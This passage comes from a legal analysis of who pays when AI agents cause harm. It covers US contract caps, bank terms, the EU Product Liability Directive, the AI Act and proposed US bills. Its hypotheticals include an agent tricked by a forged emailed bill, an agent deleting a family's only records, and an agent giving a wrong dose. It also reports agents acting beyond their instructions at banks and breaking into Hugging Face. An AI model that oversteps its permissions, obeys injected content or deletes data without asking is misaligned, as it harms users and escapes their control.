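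AI companies rely heavily on these rules in their terms. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' payments for the service. They also required businesses to indemnify OpenAI, meaning to cover its costs, against certain claims by other people. Several large developers, in turn, promise to protect business customers from copyright claims over a model's output, but this doesn't cover a customer's loss when an agent pays a thief.

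### The bank's terms

Large American banks have been telling customers not to expect the bank to return money that an agent should not have sent. On JPMorgan's earnings call of October 13, 2026, executives said that customers could face liability if an agent using their credentials took an unwanted action, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said that sharing customers' logins so that agents can move money is insecure, and that the bank blocks some services that do this. A spokesperson quoted in Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026) said JPMorgan still supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers.

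Banks have some reason for caution. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that banks found outside agents in customers' accounts, usually with the customers' permission and passwords. Some agents contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their instructions. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. Most are allowing or moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money.

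By late November, Citi and Bank of America were also warning customers about liability for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several large banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, from November 24, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes blunter wording from the agreement, including "Your use of any AI Agent is AT YOUR OWN RISK."

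The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose through unauthorized transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem promptly, and a bank's customer agreement cannot waive that protection. But a transfer generally does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the login to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Congress passed the Act in 1978, before consumers could give a login to an AI agent, so lawyers can argue about whether the agent, or the company behind it, is such a person.

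FinRegLab's fact sheet *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) warned that the usual ways of resolving payment disputes might leave consumers to bear losses caused by AI agents. Financial services lawyers expect the uncertainty to lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

### Who pays in each accident?

Suppose the forged bill in Accident A was for $3,000 and the family pays $20 a month for the agent. If nobody can find the thief, the family will probably ask the bank for a refund first. The bank will say that the family gave the agent access and that the agent authorized the payment. A parent who was fooled by the same bill and paid it by hand would often have the same trouble getting the money back.

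The family's next option is a contract claim against the vendor. Under a liability cap like OpenAI's, it could recover at most a year's fees ($240), which would leave it with a loss of $2,760. Its best chance of recovering more is to prove fraud or a violation of a consumer protection statute that the vendor's terms cannot waive, so the marketing matters most in this accident, where product liability offers the least. The developer will probably pay nothing, because the family has no contract with it and the vendor chose to let the agent pay without asking.

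In Accident B, the family may also bear the loss, partly because it is hard to value. A court might award the cost of replacing certificates and tax documents, but is unlikely to award much for the sentimental value of old letters. If the court treats the records as property, the family can bring a product liability claim against the vendor. The vendor may still invoke its cap, since section 18 of the Restatement protects only claims for harm to persons from such limits.

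The vendor might blame the model for deleting the records. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, overstepping varied with both the model and the software around it, so the family could argue that both were defective. But few lawyers would take a case worth only the cost of replacing some birth certificates, unless many households had lost records in the same way.

The claim from Accident C is the hardest to fit into product liability, but the vendor's contract offers the least protection against it. If a court accepts the design claim, the vendor is the obvious company to pay for the child's injury. The developer may also be liable if it took a substantial part in designing the agent, or if the wrong dose shows that the model itself was defective.

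Suppose the child's damages are $500,000, and a jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the vendor, 30 percent to the developer and 20 percent to the parent. In a state that lets an injured person collect everything from one defendant, the vendor might pay the full amount and then seek the developer's share of $150,000. If their license agreement caps that claim at a year's fees of $40,000, the vendor bears the remaining $110,000 of the developer's share. The cap does not reduce what the child receives, provided the vendor can pay.

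A business in Accident A would usually be in a worse position than the family. Suppose a ten-person design firm uses the same agent, and the agent pays a forged supplier invoice for $60,000. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not protect business accounts. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers, a bank can generally treat a payment as the customer's own if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A bank can also rely on the account number when the name doesn't match, unless it knows of the mismatch. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) covers both its online business service and its consumer accounts.

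The firm also has less protection against the vendor. Many consumer statutes do not cover businesses, and courts are more willing to enforce a cap on commercial losses. At $200 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit the firm's recovery to $2,400 of its $60,000 loss. If the incident also harmed one of the firm's clients and that client sued the vendor, an indemnity clause might require the firm to cover the vendor's costs.

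A larger company could negotiate a higher cap or a promise that the agent will never send money to a new bank account without approval. The design firm probably has to accept the standard terms, but it can ask its insurer whether its crime policy covers payments made by software. Many crime policies cover losses when a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money, often up to a fairly low limit, but the insurer could dispute whether an AI agent counts as an employee.

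## What does European law require from December 2026?

A vendor that sells the household agent in Europe will soon be unable to limit by contract what it owes an injured customer. The change comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. It requires the EU's 27 member states to write its rules into their own law by December 9, 2026. Manufacturers will be liable when a defective product harms a person, even if they were not at fault. States may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it.

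### Software and its manufacturers

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, while American courts still disagree about whether software is one. The preamble mentions AI systems by name and explains that the method of delivery makes no difference. The household agent is therefore a product even though it runs on remote servers for a monthly fee.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes such a model and the vendor builds its agent on it, the vendor, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects. The exemption does not apply to a supplier that charges for the software, or that takes personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

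A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this covers companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand. A company that buys a finished agent and adds only its logo is as liable as if it had written the software.

The preamble extends the rule to a company that authorizes someone else to use its name. A model developer whose "powered by" badge appears on the household agent could therefore face claims as the manufacturer of the whole agent, although under American law the badge alone would probably not be enough. The EU's Court of Justice read the old directive broadly in *Fennia v Philips* (2022), which concerned a coffee machine that had caught fire. It held that a company that lets its trademark appear on a product counts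 as the producer, even if it does nothing else to present itself as one. The developer's best reply is that a "powered by" badge identifies a part of the product, not the whole product as the name on a coffee machine does.

The definition also includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and the directive applies once the company first uses that product commercially in the EU. A European firm that builds an agent for its own offices could be liable without selling it. American product liability generally does not cover that situation.

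### Who else can the family sue?

The model is a component of the agent, whether it runs on the vendor's computers or the developer's. If a defective component makes the product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable alongside the vendor, and the injured person can collect the full amount from either. The injured person does not have to show that the developer played a substantial part in designing the agent, which the American component rule often requires.

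The developer has a defense if the problem lies in the design of the finished product or in the vendor's instructions to the developer. In Accident B, the developer could argue that the vendor chose to let the agent delete files without asking. In Accident C, the defense is weaker because the model itself produced the wrong dose, although the developer could still blame a vendor that removed a safeguard.

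Many vendors are outside the EU. A family in Lisbon that doesn't want to sue a company in California can instead sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If there is neither, the family can ask the shop that sold the product to name a responsible company, and the shop becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace, but only if it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace is the seller. An app store that sells the household agent could fall under this rule, depending on how its checkout page looks.

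### When is the agent defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular family hopes for. This is closer to the American consumer-expectations test than to the risk-utility test. A claimant does not have to propose a safer design, though evidence of one would surely help. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

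The European Union explains in the preamble that the test concerns safety, not fitness for use. If an agent files letters in the wrong folders, the family can complain to the seller under contract law, but the agent isn't unsafe. Many disappointments with narrowly labeled agents are of this kind, because the agent is merely worse at its advertised job than the vendor said.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists nine in particular. The first is the product's presentation and characteristics, including its label, design and instructions, so the marketed use matters. Marketing an agent "for household paperwork" raises what the public may expect when the agent handles bills, but it may lower that expectation when someone asks about a fever.

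But the second factor is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are a machine operator's lapse in attention and the way children behave. It also describes foreseeable use as use that could result from lawful and readily predictable human behavior. A tired parent who asks a talking assistant a medical question fits that description. A narrow label can affect how good an answer the public expects, but it probably cannot remove the question from the vendor's responsibility.

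According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If a vendor adds "not for medical questions" to its agent's setup screen, a court will consider that warning as part of the agent's presentation, along with other factors, but the agent may still be defective.

The third factor is the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The drafters reasoned that people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behavior, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm it causes. The manufacturer therefore has little room to argue that the AI acted on its own, a defense California has banned by statute. This factor applies most clearly to an agent that changes with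 use, such as one that stops asking a family to approve its payments because it remembers that they always do.

Several of the remaining factors also apply to AI agents. A court must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, and the household agent is connected to an inbox that anyone can write to. The court must also consider safety rules, including those on cybersecurity, and the needs of the intended users. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts against it. The standard example is a smoke alarm, but the same factor may apply to a "file protection" feature that a vendor sells with its agent.

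### A product the vendor never lets go of

The European Union treats software as within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, whereas a kettle leaves that control when it leaves the factory. This difference changes three of the rules.

Manufacturers normally have a defense if the defect probably did not exist when they first supplied the product. A vendor cannot use this defense when the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the household agent worked well for a year and began deleting files after the vendor switched to a new model, the vendor is liable for the change. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, and a vendor may avoid or reduce its liability if the customer did not install one.

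The date for judging safety also changes. A court considers what the public could expect when the product left the manufacturer's control, which for a subscription agent may not happen until the vendor stops supporting it. If most agents start asking before they delete files, an agent that still does not ask could become defective even though no one has altered it.

The third rule is the development-risk defense, which excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whether or not the company had it. If the product stays within the manufacturer's control, it includes research published at any time during that control. A vendor whose agent deletes records in 2027 could hardly use this defense, since Qu and colleagues had already published their tests of the same behavior.

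A product that has been substantially modified counts as a new product. A modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can meet this test. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the manufacturer puts the product on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but a substantial modification starts a new period.

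Anyone else who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the product also becomes a manufacturer. Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses the household agent, instructs it to answer questions about medicines, and offers it to customers. If the vendor was not involved, the chain is liable for the new product unless it can show that the harm came from a part its change did not affect.

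In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) considers these rules from the position of a one-person Austrian business about to release its first app. He argues that they matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. He also thinks a tax adviser who only uses ChatGPT to draft letters does not become a manufacturer, which seems right, because the adviser supplies letters rather than software.

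### Proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Europe has generally lacked the broad exchange of documents that precedes an American trial, so Article 9 lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible. The family in Accident B could ask for the log of the deletion, the agent's instructions and the results of the vendor's tests. The company may also have to create a document, for example by compiling its data in a form the family can understand. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

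If the vendor does not hand over evidence the court ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes (the preamble's example). The presumption resembles the inference Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law, but a European vendor has to rebut it by showing that the agent was not defective, and proof of care does not help.

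In complicated cases, the court also presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if this is excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive mentions machine learning in this context and adds that the claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that the difficulty exists. The vendor can rebut this presumption, like the others.

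Business groups find these terms vague. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The request is reasonable because it is not yet clear what counts as an obvious malfunction in a product that gives a slightly different answer each time.

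### Which losses count

Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, can claim for their losses under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property, or to property used partly for work | Yes |
| Property used only for work | No |
| The defective product itself | No |
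| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Yes |
| Data used for work, even in part | No |
| Money lost without any covered damage | No |
| A privacy breach or discrimination by itself | No |

Mixed private and professional use rules out a claim for data but not for property. A parent can claim if the agent ruins a laptop used for both work and games, but not if it deletes a spreadsheet used for both the family budget and a small business. The drafters gave the risk of too many lawsuits as their reason for excluding mixed-use data.

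Once there is covered damage, the claimant can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026), an article for Dutch consumers, notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears.

Contract terms cannot exclude or limit this liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it. Vendors and developers may still divide the cost between themselves. The directive lets a small software company agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it. The best-known model developers are too large for that provision, so national law will determine whether they can enforce their liability caps against a vendor.

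### The three accidents in Europe

Accident A falls outside the directive because the family lost money to a thief and suffered no other damage. This is a little strange, because most of the other rules would favor the family. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, and the preamble mentions third parties who exploit a security weakness. If the thief's email had instead tricked the agent into deleting the family's photographs, the vendor could not have reduced its liability by blaming the thief.

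The family would have to rely on other law, which the directive leaves in place. A separate EU directive from 2019 requires digital products to match what the seller says publicly, including in advertisements, so the advertisement is the best evidence in Accident A in Europe too. The 2019 directive leaves damages to national law, so the amount the family can recover will vary by country.

In Accident B, the directive helps the family more than American law does. A claimant in the United States may have to argue that scanned records are property, whereas the directive expressly covers private data, including the cost of restoring it. If the family spends €300 replacing certificates, it can claim that amount even if the vendor's terms cap liability. It gets nothing for a file that it can download again or that the vendor restores for free. The letters with sentimental value are again the difficult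 part, because national law decides whether that loss can be compensated.

The family must also show a defect. It would call the deletion an obvious malfunction, and the vendor would reply that a request to clean up folders implies some deletion. The family has the stronger argument because the agent deleted the only copies. If the court does not find the malfunction obvious, the family can still use the presumption for complicated cases. The vendor could ask the court to reduce the damages, arguing that the family was negligent to keep no backup.

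In Accident C, the child's injury is plainly covered, but the vendor would argue that information caused it. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on.

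The parents would answer that the software produced the agent's advice while running, and that nobody wrote it in advance. The directive describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", so the parents' reading seems better. If an AI system's output counted only as information, a program that calculates doses for a hospital would fall outside the directive, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended. But the vendor can cite *Krone*, and no court has decided the point.

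If the claim survives, the parent's carelessness may matter less than in the United States. A manufacturer's liability falls when the injured person, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault. A child is not responsible for a parent, so on the directive's wording the parent is a third party whose conduct does not reduce what the vendor owes the child. National law may let the vendor recover part of the money from the parent afterward.

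### From when, and where?

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", and the old directive was to cover products supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on December 9. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

Products that reach the market before the new rules take effect stay under the old law. For physical goods, EU law generally counts each unit separately, so a kettle of a 2024 design that reaches the market in January 2027 falls under the new rules. An online agent isn't sold in units, so if the vendor launched the household agent in 2025 and a family subscribes in 2027, a court will have to decide whether the vendor supplied a new product. A substantial update after December 8 would almost certainly bring the agent under the new rules,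 and agents often receive large updates.

At least four states had passed laws implementing the directive by early December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Germany followed in October, as Januschewsky notes, while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a Swedish parliamentary committee backed the government's bill on November 19, and the law is planned to take effect on January 1, 2027, about three weeks late. At the time of Reed Smith's survey, the Dutch and Slovak bills were on course to be adopted in the fall, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

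If Austria misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a family in Vienna generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone, because a directive binds governments. Austrian courts would still have to read existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the family might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland does not allow the development-risk defense, which the directive permits. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of the presumption for difficult cases, which would make the presumption easier to use. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this change.

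### "Intended purpose" in the AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets out what companies must do to prevent harm. Authorities can fine companies that break it, but it does not entitle injured people to compensation. Its most detailed duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. These are systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, or that are used for purposes listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and grading students.

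Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends for it. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Evidence of the intended purpose includes the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A vendor that advertises an agent to hiring managers therefore cannot avoid high-risk status by writing "not for recruitment" in its terms. If the vendor sells the agent only for household paperwork, the agent is probably not high-risk, even though the underlying model could rank job applicants.

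Under the AI Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse, but foreseeable misuse does not normally make an ordinary system high-risk. A narrow label therefore protects a vendor more under the AI Act than under the Product Liability Directive. In Accident C, the label may keep the agent out of the high-risk category, but it does not prevent the injured child from bringing a claim.

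Under Article 25, a company that modifies the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. This would apply to a staffing agency that rebrands a general assistant as a tool for ranking applicants. It would arguably also apply to a small firm that bought the household agent for its invoices and began using it to sort applications for its own vacancies, though the firm might not realize it.

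The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This gives a developer a good reason to exclude high-risk uses in its terms. But the exclusion does not necessarily protect the developer from an injured person's claim, because the Product Liability Directive allows no contractual limits on liability and takes account of foreseeable use.

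Most of these duties do not yet apply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a 2026 package of amendments, known as the omnibus, scaled back the AI Act and delayed a core part of it. The delayed part, the rules for high-risk systems, will now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. The delay also affects compensation. A claimant can have a court presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, for example by lacking a legally required log, but a product cannot break the AI Act's high-risk rules until they apply.

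### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the Product Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. A person who sues over carelessness has to connect a company's mistake to what the AI system did, and that link may be hidden in the software. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed the link between a breach of a duty of care and the system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant had committed the breach, that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

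The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc describes the decision as part of the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

The argument returned after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen repeatedly maintained at a Dublin summit in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament thought the law had gaps and did not fully protect people or European businesses when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

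On October 22 the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the question in Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which people call dangerous junk, not innovation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member who had led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

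Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation. A company can be fined under the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the person it harmed, and the omnibus postponed many of the duties she relied on. Van Sparrentak's comparison is flawed because, from December 9, the maker of an AI product that injures someone at home will be liable on much the same terms as the maker of the charger. The Product Liability Directive still leaves gaps. Hugging Face could not claim for its own losses under it because it is a company, and a test that takes place outside the EU may not involve a product on the European market.

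Reviving the proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would fill only some of these gaps. It would have made fault easier to prove, including for businesses, but it left national law to decide which losses can be compensated. French courts award compensation for purely financial harm fairly readily, while German negligence law mostly does not. Even with the directive in force, the family in Accident A might recover its $3,000 in Lyon but get nothing from a negligence claim in Cologne.

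## What would proposed and newly enacted American rules change?

The European Union has settled by statute several questions that American courts are still deciding case by case, including whether software is a product. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would do the same, but none of those discussed here had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. States have enacted more AI laws, but few of those laws let an injured person sue.

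Some of the proposals cover ordinary products, while others cover only catastrophes, such as an event that kills a hundred people or destroys $1 billion of property. An agent marketed for a narrow use will seldom cause harm near that scale, so a company could obey every catastrophe rule and still sell a household agent that pays forged bills.

### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American counterpart to the European directive is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on September 29, 2025. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced", the first stage. The bill treats AI systems as products, and its definition of an AI system includes software that makes or facilitates "recommendations, actions, or decisions". The household agent would qualify both when it pays a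 bill and when it gives advice.

A person could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability for a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Much of the wording comes from the Restatement (Third), including the usual requirement to identify a reasonable alternative design, which does not apply if the existing design is "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence.

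The largest change for the household agent's customers is that "harm" includes financial injury. The family in Accident A could bring a design claim over the $3,000 it lost to the thief, and the family in Accident B would not have to show that scanned records are property. Companies could not use their terms to "unreasonably" limit liability, so a cap of one year's fees might not hold. The court could also award legal fees, which might make lawyers willing to take a claim for a few thousand dollars.

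The ten-person design firm that lost $60,000 might recover nothing under the bill. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general.

A false factual statement about the product in its marketing breaches an express warranty. The claimant has to show that the breach caused harm but, unlike in sales law, does not have to show that the statement was part of the bargain. Marketing can also affect who is liable. A deployer, meaning a business that operates an AI system for itself or others, is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Uses that the developer intended do not count as modification or misuse. If the developer never specified an intended use, a court would infer one from "the targeted market and manner of distribution".

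The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in more lawsuits. Its chief executive, Linda Lipsen, said in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that victims could go before a judge and jury "just as they can with any other product". The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), which defense lawyers write, objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot cases in which no court had yet decided liability. It also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This matters little for software because a vendor's customers all receive the same code.

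Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would also allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. Unlike Durbin and Hawley, she would override much state AI regulation, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

### Accident C under the AI LEAD Act

In Accident C, the parents' first difficulty is that a wrong dose looks like bad information rather than a defective product. The AI LEAD Act would largely remove that difficulty, since giving a recommendation is one of the things that make software a covered product. The vendor could still raise a First Amendment defense. The bill includes a statement that its framework does not implicate "expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question by statute.

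The vendor would next argue that it sold the agent for paperwork. But the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", and strict liability covers products that people use or misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way. The vendor could point out that the same definition begins with "intended or known" characteristics and claim that it never knew its agent would discuss medicine, but that claim is hard to believe from anyone who licenses a general-purpose model. The parents could again propose an alternative design in which the agent refers questions about doses to a pharmacist.

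The vendor might do better to call itself a deployer. It would argue that the product is the developer's model, and that building a narrow agent on it was not a substantial modification because the developer expected businesses to do so. If the court agreed, it would have to dismiss the vendor from the case, provided the developer was also a defendant and could pay. The parents would answer that the defective product is the household agent, and that the vendor is its developer because the bill's definition covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns" a product. Their reading seems better, since the vendor decided how the agent would respond to a question about a fever. But the bill has no clear rule for an AI system that contains another company's AI system.

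The parents would therefore sue both companies. Under the bill, they would not have to show that the model developer played a substantial part in designing the agent, which the component rule often requires. They would still have to prove that the model itself was defective. The bill also limits what a developer can put in its contracts with deployers, so a court might refuse to enforce a cap like the $40,000 one in the earlier example.

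A failure-to-warn claim is also possible. The bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18, but this would not help the parents because an adult asked the question. The child would have plenty of time to sue because the four-year limit does not start running until an injured minor turns 18. The bill has no section on carelessness by the claimant or a parent, so courts would have to decide how far state comparative-fault rules still apply.

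### Bills about catastrophes

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the OpenAI-backed bill, SB 3444, would protect developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, from liability for catastrophes. The protection would cover incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, even if someone used the model to make a biological weapon. To qualify, a developer would need a public safety plan and must not have caused the incident intentionally or recklessly.

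Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. One provision covers ordinary products and would make a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The injured child in Accident C might have a claim against the model's developer under that provision.

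Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. By June, Representative Lori Trahan's office was listing a different Illinois measure, SB 315, among the leading state laws on frontier safety.

The Future of Life Institute takes nearly the opposite position to SB 3444 in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a template for state legislatures published in July 2026. The template would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for people who use explosives. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the thresholds at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, reached in one event or over 12 months. Victims could sue without proving a defect, and businesses that merely deploy a model would be exempt.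 A developer that published its model for download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

A second template, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would apply to smaller accidents. It would make frontier models products under a state's existing law and treat the developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. According to the institute's accompanying summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), "narrow, single-task tools are excluded". The exclusion depends on what the model can do, so a vendor could not qualify by advertising a general model for one task.

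The summary is less clear about whether the vendor itself would be liable. One passage limits liability to frontier developers, while another allows distributors and deployers to share it. The template also covers only models that meet a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Llama-3.3, which rarely refused disguised off-topic requests in *OffTopicEval*, took less than a tenth of that to train. A vendor could therefore avoid the law by choosing a smaller model that is worse at refusing requests outside its intended use.

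Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by Trahan's office, explains that large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties. The draft would leave product liability claims to existing law.

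In September, senators were also discussing a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The government could also block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would owe this duty to a regulator, unlike the duty of care in negligence, which is owed to the person who gets hurt.

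Anthropic had been circulating its own federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This bill also has little to do with harms like an agent losing a family's records.

The table compares five of these measures.

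| | AI LEAD Act | Institute's product template | Institute's catastrophe template | Illinois SB 3444 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Senate bill, not passed | Template for states | Template for states | Illinois bill, April 2026 | House discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Is AI a product? | Yes | Yes, if a frontier model | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Left to existing law |
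| Do marketing claims matter? | Yes | As in existing state law | No | No | As in existing law |
| Who is liable? | Developers, sometimes deployers | Mainly frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, rarely | Frontier developers, for penalties |
| Is fault needed? | Not for warranty or strict liability | As in existing state law | No | Intent or recklessness | Breach of the act's duties |
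| Does compliance protect? | No, but it is evidence | No, but safety measures count | No | Yes | Not from product claims |
| Does it displace state law? | Only where they conflict | No | No | It narrows Illinois law | Laws on model development, for three years |

### Bills about agents

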